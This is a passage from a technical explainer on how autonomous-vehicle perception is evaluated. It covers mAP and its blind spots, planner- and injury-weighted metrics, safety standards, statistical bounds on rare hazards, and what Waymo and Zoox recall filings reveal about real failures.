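A detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Both depend on the score threshold, so benchmarks combine them over all thresholds. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give the standard definitions:

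AP of class c = ∫₀¹ P_c(R) dR

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_N) / N

P_c(R) is the precision for class c at recall R. The mean average precision, mAP, is the average over the N listed classes.

Suppose a test contains four pedestrians and the detector reports four, ranked here by score.

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
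| 0.6 | No | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each pedestrian the detector finds adds 0.25 to recall, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. The fourth pedestrian adds nothing because the detector never finds them.

### What the average hides

An object with no class does not appear in any of the N per-class terms averaged in mAP, so a detector can miss every mattress on the road and still have an mAP of 100%. AlShami and colleagues similarly criticize KITTI and nuScenes for not explicitly testing how a system handles novel obstacles.

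The score also does not account for where an error occurs. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Missing either lowers recall by the same amount.

A detector that misses a person can get a higher mAP than one that detects her but gets the class wrong, although the misclassified detection is much more useful to a planner. Suppose a dataset labels a woman walking a bicycle as a pedestrian, and a detector reports her as a cyclist. This counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false cyclist. The false cyclist lowers the average precision for cyclists unless its confidence score is lower than that of every correct cyclist detection. If the detector had reported nothing, only the pedestrian score would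 have fallen.

Averaging over classes hides other differences. In the nuScenes challenge, road barriers and pedestrians each account for a tenth of mAP.

mAP can also fail to penalize late detections. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) reports that as a detector's delay increased, the driving score of a planner that used its output fell, while mAP stayed at 100%. The direction of a position error also mattered. With objects placed farther from the car than they really were, mAP was 83.3%, but a version of mAP that accounts for planning fell to 24.7%.

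The nuScenes Detection Score, or NDS, addresses some of these problems. Half of it is mAP, and the other half measures errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the objects the detector found. But the formula caps each error at 1, so a speed error of 10 metres per second lowers the score no more than an error of 1 metre per second.

### Rare objects and false alarms

Tests of unknown-object detectors usually report AUROC and FPR95. Neither metric depends on how common unknown objects are. This makes results easier to compare, but the metrics give little indication of how many alarms a car would raise.

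Suppose a fleet encounters a million objects, of which 100 are unknown. A detector catches 95% of the unknown objects and wrongly flags 5% of the known ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | 95 | 5 |
| Known | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 flags are right, or about 0.2%. If π is the share of objects that are unknown, t the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

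share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This detector would be excellent by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 99% if the scores of known and unknown objects follow bell curves of equal width. For half of its flags to be correct, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.0095%, or one known object in 10,500.

Average precision depends on how rare the unknowns are. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the lidar system with the best AUROC, 91.7%, had an average precision of only 4.44% for outlier points. The system with the highest average precision, 12.57%, had to flag every known point to catch 95% of the outliers. It apparently ranked some outliers very high and others near the bottom. A developer who looked at only one of these metrics could choose either system, depending on the metric.

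### Combining several frames

Most objects appear in many successive frames, so a car can wait for repeated flags before it reacts. Suppose it requires five flags in a row and errors are independent between frames. The chance of flagging a known object five times is 0.05⁵, about three in ten million, so the million objects produce 0.3 false alarms on average. The detector still catches 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the unknown objects, and more than 99% of its alarms are now correct.

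Errors in successive frames are not independent, however, because the object, the lighting and the network stay the same. If the detector mistakes a bush for an unknown object in one frame, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Suppose that 0.5% of known objects are so unusual that the detector flags them in every frame, and that the remaining false alarms are random. The overall false-alarm rate per frame can still be 5%, but about 5,000 known objects now pass the five-frame test, so only about 1.5% of the alarms are correct.

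A rough formula gives the number of independent frames that n frames are worth when every pair has a correlation of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten frames with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.8 independent frames. Collecting more frames also takes time. At ten frames per second, five frames span 0.4 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 8 metres.

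Real detectors make errors that last much longer. Kaul and colleagues show a phantom object about 20 metres ahead of a car that persisted for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. In another recording, no detection matched a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds. The tracker may cause some of this persistence by keeping a false object alive between detections. Their matching rule counts an object as missed if the detection is more than 2 metres off, so the system may have detected something near the vehicle. Even so, counting frames separately in a test would greatly overstate the amount of evidence. Developers should count objects, or whole encounters, and report how many the system gets wrong for long enough to matter.

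### Comparing the plans

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure how much a detector's errors would change the car's plan. Their metric is called planning KL-divergence, or PKL. It takes four steps to compute:

1. Train a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go. The network sees a map and the boxes of nearby objects over the past two seconds. For each of a series of future moments, about four seconds in all, it gives a probability for every cell of a grid with cells 0.3 metres wide.
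2. Run this planner on the true boxes from the annotators.
3. Run it again on the boxes from the detector.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions at each future moment, and add up the results.

In symbols, with o* for the true boxes, o for the detected ones and x for the car's future position,

PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x at time t + Δ, given o*) ‖ p(x at time t + Δ, given o) )

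where the sum runs over the future moments Δ. The score is zero for a perfect detector.

For simplicity, suppose the planner considers two outcomes at one future moment, stopping and driving on. With the true boxes, it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 because a pedestrian is in the road. If the detector misses her, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, the probabilities might change to 0.89 and 0.11, a divergence of about 0.0005.

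Philion and colleagues tested this by deleting five vehicles from each scene. PKL got worse when the deleted vehicles were closer or faster, whereas NDS hardly changed. For 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed, they also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. This is modest evidence, because the errors were artificial and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

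### A small swerve can be worse than a large one

A large change in a car's plan can do less harm than a small one. Li and Yang (2023) point out in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* that a long detour around a traffic cone that does not exist can change the plan more than a slight swerve that hits a real cone, even though the collision is worse.

Their metric, TIP, compares the planner's expected utilities instead of its paths. Let a* be the best action in the true scene p, and let q be the scene as the perception system reports it. EU is expected utility. Then

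TIP = min over actions a of [ (EU_q(a*) − EU_q(a)) − (EU_p(a*) − EU_p(a)) ]

In one of the paper's examples, a cone stands at the side of the road, clear of the car. Hitting it has a utility of −10, hard braking −5 and driving past it 0, so driving on is better than braking by 5. If the perception system places the cone in the car's path, driving on appears worse than braking by 5. The error shifts the comparison by 10, and TIP is −10.

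The two metrics can disagree about which miss is worst. Li and Yang simulated a car travelling at 14 metres per second that needed about 30 metres to stop. PKL rated a missed obstacle as worse the closer it was. TIP rated the miss at 30 metres as the worst, because the car would have hit an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres even after detecting it. TIP's ranking makes sense if all collisions are equally bad. But braking at 4 metres per second squared over 20 metres would have cut the speed from 14 to 6 metres per second, ignoring any delay, and that could determine whether a pedestrian survives.

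### Braking effort and injury risk

Other metrics avoid the need for a planner by calculating what an error would demand of the car. Kaul and colleagues start with the constant braking needed to avoid hitting an object ahead:

a = v² / (2(R − v t))

Here v is the speed at which the gap is closing, R is the distance to the object and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. This version assumes the object keeps a constant speed. For a stationary object 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the required braking is about 4.5 metres per second squared. At 22 metres it would be 12.5, which exceeds the cap of 10 they use for emergency braking.

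For a missed object, the metric is the highest braking demand during the miss. For a phantom object, it is the average demand multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed lost to needless braking. The table compares three systems on cars in nuScenes.

| System | Phantom tracks | Total speed lost (m/s) | Missed tracks | Total of peak braking demands (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
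| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT produces fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they last longer and slow the vehicle more. BEVFusion has by far the fewest phantoms but also the most misses. Choosing between BEVFusion and AB3DMOT requires deciding how many needless slowdowns are as bad as one missed car, which is the same judgment needed to set the cost matrix.

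These totals are rough. The method checks whether a collision is physically possible but ignores lanes, and about 90% of the misses it rated critical for cars were outside the vehicle's path. All three systems used a score threshold of 0.1, which does not mean the same thing for each. Speed lost is also a poor measure of danger. A phantom that caused mild braking for 12 seconds scored 17.5, while one that required braking at 6.4 metres per second squared for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5, even though the shorter one seems more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

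*EPSM* weighs each missed object by how soon a collision would happen and how badly it would injure someone. For time to collision (TTC, in seconds), the urgency is

1 / (1 + exp(3(TTC − 2.5)))

*EPSM*'s urgency score is 0.99 when the time to collision is one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that, by time to collision, only colliding objects are critical, which excludes near misses. *EPSM* therefore also uses the time and distance of the closest approach. For pedestrians, it sets the urgency to 1 within a circle of about 5 to 6 metres, because they can change direction suddenly. A car travelling at 20 metres per second crosses that distance in 0.3 seconds, so this rule suits slow traffic better than fast roads.

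The severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. In the pedestrian model, a 49-year-old hit at 63 km/h, about the speed of the Tempe collision, has a 97% chance of serious injury or death and a 32% chance of death. At 30 km/h, the chance of serious injury or death is 40%. The final score gives the most weight to the worst miss in the scene.

In one simulated scene, the system failed to detect a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The object-safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the object-safety score in 159 accident scenarios. Their results show that it responds to dangerous misses, but they do not rank real detectors because the sensors were simulated.

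### Do the rankings change?

Consequence-weighted metrics often rank whole systems in the same order as standard scores do. Li and Yang compared three real detectors, and NDS, PKL and TIP ranked them identically. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports four results with precisions of 0.52, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.32, and their safety scores of 0.58, 0.47, 0.19 and 0.13 follow the same order. However, the second and third results are much closer in precision than in safety.

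The metrics differ more on individual scenes and small improvements. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, NDS tended to rise throughout, but neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh. In 258 pairs of scenes where TIP and another metric differed on which error was worse, ten drivers chose the same error as TIP 82% of the time when the other metric was NDS and 61% of the time when it was PKL.

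A metric that agrees with human judgment may not predict crashes. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested the link between metrics and driving results more directly by connecting 16 detectors to the same planner and running them in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the driving results. The displacement errors measure how far the planned path moves when the planner gets detected objects instead of true ones.

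| Metric | Driving score | Number of collisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average displacement error | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Final displacement error | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The standard scores correlated more strongly with collisions than the planner-based ones did. Weighting average precision by objects' closeness to the car raised its correlation to 0.96.

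Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL or TIP, which might do better than displacement errors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a comparison of planners, also cites earlier findings that displacement errors do not reliably track driving performance. Schreier and colleagues tested only 16 detectors, so a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.95, and the differences in the driving-score column could be due to chance. Some of the detectors were half-trained versions, and it is easier to predict which of two detectors leads to better driving when one is clearly worse. The case for planner-based metrics rests mostly on comparisons between similar detectors, which this experiment doesn't settle.

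### Flaws that the metrics inherit

A planner-based metric can only penalise errors that change its planner's plan. If the planner brakes late for every pedestrian, failing to detect one barely changes the plan, so the metric rates the miss as minor. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave two planners the ground-truth objects in the same events. One succeeded in 89.7% of them and the other in only 56.8%, so the second planner's own mistakes would obscure many differences between detectors. Li and Yang acknowledge this dependence and recommend testing the planner thoroughly first and comparing only scores obtained with the same planner.

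PKL also doesn't change when a detector calls a pedestrian a cyclist or a vehicle, as long as the box is in the right place. Its planner takes eight input layers, three for the map and five for the boxes at different moments, and none of them encodes the class. If the Uber system's boxes for the woman in Tempe were accurate, PKL would have been close to zero until the crash, even though the changes of class spoiled the forecast of her path. A metric can detect that kind of failure only if it uses the same prediction module and planner as the car.

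Unlabelled objects distort all of these metrics because each one treats the annotators' boxes as the truth. As with safety-weighted training losses, the penalty for detecting an unlabelled mattress is largest when the mattress is directly ahead, so weighting errors by consequence makes the score more misleading. To avoid this, developers need to label everything the car could hit, including objects with no specific class.

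### What the standards ask

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as a label set with no class for wheelchair users, or inadequate performance, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set and justify that level themselves. They must also keep monitoring for new hazards once the cars are on the road.

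ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to components that use machine learning. It calls for developers to derive safety requirements for the training and test data as well as the network, and to look for gaps, such as a missing class, between the data and the conditions in which the car will drive.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard asks developers to argue that the perception system's ontology (its classes and how they relate) adequately covers the places and conditions where the vehicle operates. It also calls for indicators that would reveal a false assumption in the argument. For example, a developer could assume that the car encounters an object outside the ontology's classes once every 1,000 kilometres, then monitor the actual rate.

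UN Regulation No. 157, which applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, requires that an active system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Its track tests use familiar targets, such as a stationary car or a pedestrian, so for less familiar objects the approval authority relies mainly on an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis. The UN's broader regulation for automated driving systems, as drafted, puts more weight on such audits, a safety case, and reports from cars in service.

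These documents call for an argument that the unknown risk is small, but none prescribes a list of classes or a minimum mAP, so developers have to supply the numbers.

### Bounding the rate of unlisted hazards

A test can limit how often something happens even if nobody can describe it in advance. Suppose a fleet drives T kilometres without a harmful event involving an unlisted object. If such events occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none is exp(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so with 95% confidence

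λ ≤ 3 / T

If a fleet drives ten million kilometres without an event, we can be 95% confident that the event rate is at most about one per 3.3 million kilometres. If one event had occurred, that limit would be about one per 2.1 million kilometres. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, the fleet would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without an event. That would take 100 cars nearly seven years of driving day and night at 50 km/h.

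Developers can reduce the distance they must drive to measure safety by estimating separately how often the car meets unlisted objects and how often it then fails. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 such encounters in a million kilometres, and annotators name each object. If 60 kinds of object appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is 60 / 1,000, or 6%. The car would then meet a new kind about once every 17,000 kilometres.

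The developer can use a test track to stage encounters with the kinds of object already seen. If the car handles 3,000 representative encounters without failing, its failure rate in such encounters is at most 0.1%, or about one failure per million kilometres. But these tests don't measure how the car handles new kinds of object. It could fail every time it meets one, so the overall bound is no better than one failure per 17,000 kilometres.

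A developer can tighten that bound by keeping some kinds of object out of the training data and design process. Suppose 300 kinds are held back, and the car then correctly handles one encounter with each. Its failure rate on new kinds is at most 1%, or one failure per 1.7 million kilometres. Testing it on 3,000 mattresses instead would not give a tighter bound, because a car that handles one mattress will probably handle the next. The held-back kinds also have to resemble those the car will meet on the road, which is hardest to check for the strangest objects.

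These measurements depend on finding the encounters. If the fleet logs only objects that its own detector reports, it will never count the ones that the detector treats as background. Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of how many are missing. Suppose people reviewing the video find 80 unlogged objects, software that looks for unexplained lidar returns finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The software found 48 of the reviewers' 80 objects, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the unlogged objects, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two searches found 92 different objects, which leaves about eight that both missed. The estimate is too low if the same objects are hard for both searches to find, as a flat, dark object on wet asphalt probably is.

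## What recalls of driverless cars show

A driverless car might hit a mattress because it failed to detect it, misclassified it as a plastic bag, assigned too low a penalty to hitting it, or recognised the danger and still chose the wrong action. Dataset tests usually examine one of these faults at a time. Recalls offer some evidence from real roads, because US law requires manufacturers to describe safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

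The table covers six recalls by Waymo and one by Zoox, which has a much smaller fleet of driverless taxis. Each company owns the cars it recalls, so a recall usually means that the company updates its own software.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault the company describes | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | 444 | Wrong motion forecast | Software |
| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | Low damage score, combined with three other conditions | Software and map |
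| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | Detection or response | Software |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Wrong action | Software |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop | Restricted operation, for the time being |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Restricted operation, then software and operational changes |
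| Heavy smoke (Zoox), July 2026 | 105 | Failure to detect and respond | Operational measures, then software |

### What a filing contains

The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in its filings on the pole and the chains, and Waymo and Zoox left the field empty in the four later filings. Any explanation is in the description of the defect or the chronology, and is sometimes only one sentence long. None of the six filings mentions a training loss, a label set or training data, so they can't show whether a different loss would have prevented a failure.

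The manufacturer also writes the account of the failure and has an interest in how the failure looks. NHTSA can ask for more information. After Waymo filed the flood recall without a final remedy, NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report.

The vehicle counts in recall filings give the number of cars that ran the software, not the number of collisions. Waymo's filing on the pole covers 672 vehicles but describes only one collision. The filings also leave out the encounters that went well. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, but it did not say how many towed vehicles its cars had passed safely, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate per encounter.

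None of the seven recalls is about needless braking, so a remedy that made the cars brake for more harmless objects could still look like a complete success in these documents.

### A familiar object that moved in an unfamiliar way

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and the damage was minor.

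Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to its software incorrectly predicting the motion of the pickup, which persistently pointed in a different direction from the tow truck. Many trackers assume that a vehicle moves roughly the way it faces. That assumption would fail for a vehicle towed backwards, but Waymo does not say whether its software made it.

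In this case, as in the Tempe crash, the system made a wrong forecast for an object its sensors had already detected. As with a person walking a bicycle, the difficulty was that two familiar objects moved as one. The case fits none of the four faults exactly. Waymo does not report that the system missed the pickup or misclassified it, and "vehicle" would have been the correct class.

The second collision also matters for safety statistics because cars in a fleet run the same software, so a scene that causes one to fail will probably cause others to fail. Waymo began to deploy a fix nine days after the collision and finished on 12 January 2024. Its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (NHTSA, 2024), covers 444 vehicles.

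### The damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score.
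3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. The name suggests an estimate of the harm from hitting an object, which would make it similar to an entry in a cost matrix. The perception system had presumably detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score.

Under the expected-loss rule, detection alone would not be enough. Suppose steering around an object has a loss of 1 and hitting a pole should have a loss of 20, but the system assigns hitting it a loss of 0.5. The system would then drive on even if it were certain that the pole was there, because 0.5 is less than 1.

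Of all the recalls, this one comes closest to a wrong cost, but the filing gives no reason for the low score. The system might have recognised a pole and underrated the damage, or it might have mistaken the pole for something soft, such as tall weeds. In the second case, the low score would be correct for the class, and the error would be in the classification.

Other conditions can protect a car from the effects of one bad score. A hard edge on the map would have kept the car away from the pole, and a rubbish bin beside the pole might have done the same. Waymo updated its software to respond better to poles and added hard road edges to its map where permanent objects of this kind stand next to the drivable surface.

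### Objects that the car may not have detected

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox describes the clearest case of a missed object. A car that was stopped or barely moving could, in rare cases, drive off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Zoox says the system is very unlikely to lose track of someone while the car is in motion. A classifier that identified the person perfectly on first sight would not have solved this, because the system needed to keep a record that someone was there.

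*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025) attributes the collisions with chains and gates to how the automated driving system (ADS) detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", so Waymo leaves open which was at fault. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more. Nobody was injured in any of the 16.

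Either fault could explain a collision with a chain. At 20 metres, a lidar's rows of readings can be 7 centimetres apart, so a horizontal chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two of them. At 5 metres, the rows are less than 2 centimetres apart, so the lidar's beams should hit the chain, but the car then has little room to stop. A system could also detect a chain and treat it as harmless. Gates are much larger, so thinness would not explain the collisions with them. The filing doesn't specify how many of the 16 cases involved each fault, or whether the label set had a class for chains or gates.

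The chain recall came out of a wider investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) explains that the agency opened the investigation after 22 reports of unexpected driving that led to crashes or possible traffic violations. Waymo says it was already working on the problem by then. Its new software reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 and, according to Waymo, "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, though the company gives no figure for the reduction.

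Smoke poses a different problem because the danger may be something hidden behind it. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox writes that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" and that this was the only such event it had experienced.

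Zoox says the update improves an existing ability to detect smoke, so the software apparently already had some way to represent it. Making the detector more sensitive could also cause false alarms, since exhaust steam can look much like smoke on camera. The filing does not explain how Zoox balanced false alarms against missed smoke.

### Hazards that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed. The car therefore responded inadequately to a hazard it had detected.

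The fault could still lie in either the costs or the planner, because both can produce a wrong action. Suppose a needless stop costs 1, while slowing down costs 0.2 if the water is shallow and 50 if it is deep. The car should then stop once the probability of deep water exceeds about 1.6%. If the developers had assumed that slowing down nearly removes the danger, and had used 2 instead of 50, the car would slow down rather than stop at any probability up to about 44%. An outside observer could not distinguish this from a planner that had the right costs but did not use them. Waymo does not say which fault occurred or what probability the system gave to deep water.

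A closer look may not help much either, because cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of murky water, not its depth.

Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On the school bus recall, Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars stopped, or started to, and then drove on too early. The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move it out of the way.

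In this case, the system first responded correctly to the bus, but then a less important goal overrode the more important one. Although the feature was not new, Waymo says the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the system sometimes concluded that it was blocking a vehicle when it should have stayed put. A test of the new prediction method by itself might have missed this, because the harm came from how the planner used the predictions.

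Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to this behaviour. Its update stopped the system from ranking clearing the way above waiting for the bus.

### Closed lanes

A construction zone is made up of many objects. A detector could find and correctly classify every cone, achieving perfect average precision on cones, and the system could still fail to recognize that a row of them closes the lane.

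Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version of 2 July, states that these cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes in freeway construction zones. Waymo attributes these entries to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

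The "and/or" covers two different failures. The software may have detected a closed lane but ranked its danger too low when swerving to avoid another hazard, or it may have failed to recognise the construction zone and so had no such danger to rank. Waymo doesn't say which explanation applies to particular cars. Its remedy doesn't settle the question, because the new software both improves recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority.

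Summaries can omit this distinction. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributes the recall to a repeated failure to recognise closures and construction zones. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall describes the outcome, which is that the car may enter a closed zone. A researcher using such summaries to sort recalls by cause could easily count this one as a pure perception failure.

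The 13 entries are also weaker statistical evidence than 13 independent failures would be. The usual method for setting a limit on an event rate from test driving assumes that events are independent, but 12 of the entries happened on two days, probably because several cars met the same closures.

### Maps, software and restricted operation

Waymo's quickest remedy was to keep its cars away from the hazard. On the day of the flood, it restricted driving through weather-related controls and map changes that excluded times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. A company can apply such a restriction before diagnosing the fault, because it works whether the fault lies in detection, the cost function or planning. However, the car still can't handle the hazard, and on 6 May Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

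Map changes suit permanent hazards. Marking a hard edge beside a utility pole on the map protects the car even if its perception system makes the same mistake about the pole again, but the map won't show a mattress that has just fallen off a truck.

Software can address such objects, but outsiders have little means of checking whether it does. After problems with construction zones, Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated its software and began resuming freeway service on 25 June 2026. The new software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. Waymo changed its operations as well, to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance.

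Later events cast doubt on two of the software remedies. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA asked in November 2026 whether the school bus update had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The recall covered only cars that stopped, or began to, and then moved off too soon, so some later violations could have a different cause. The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway driving across the United States.
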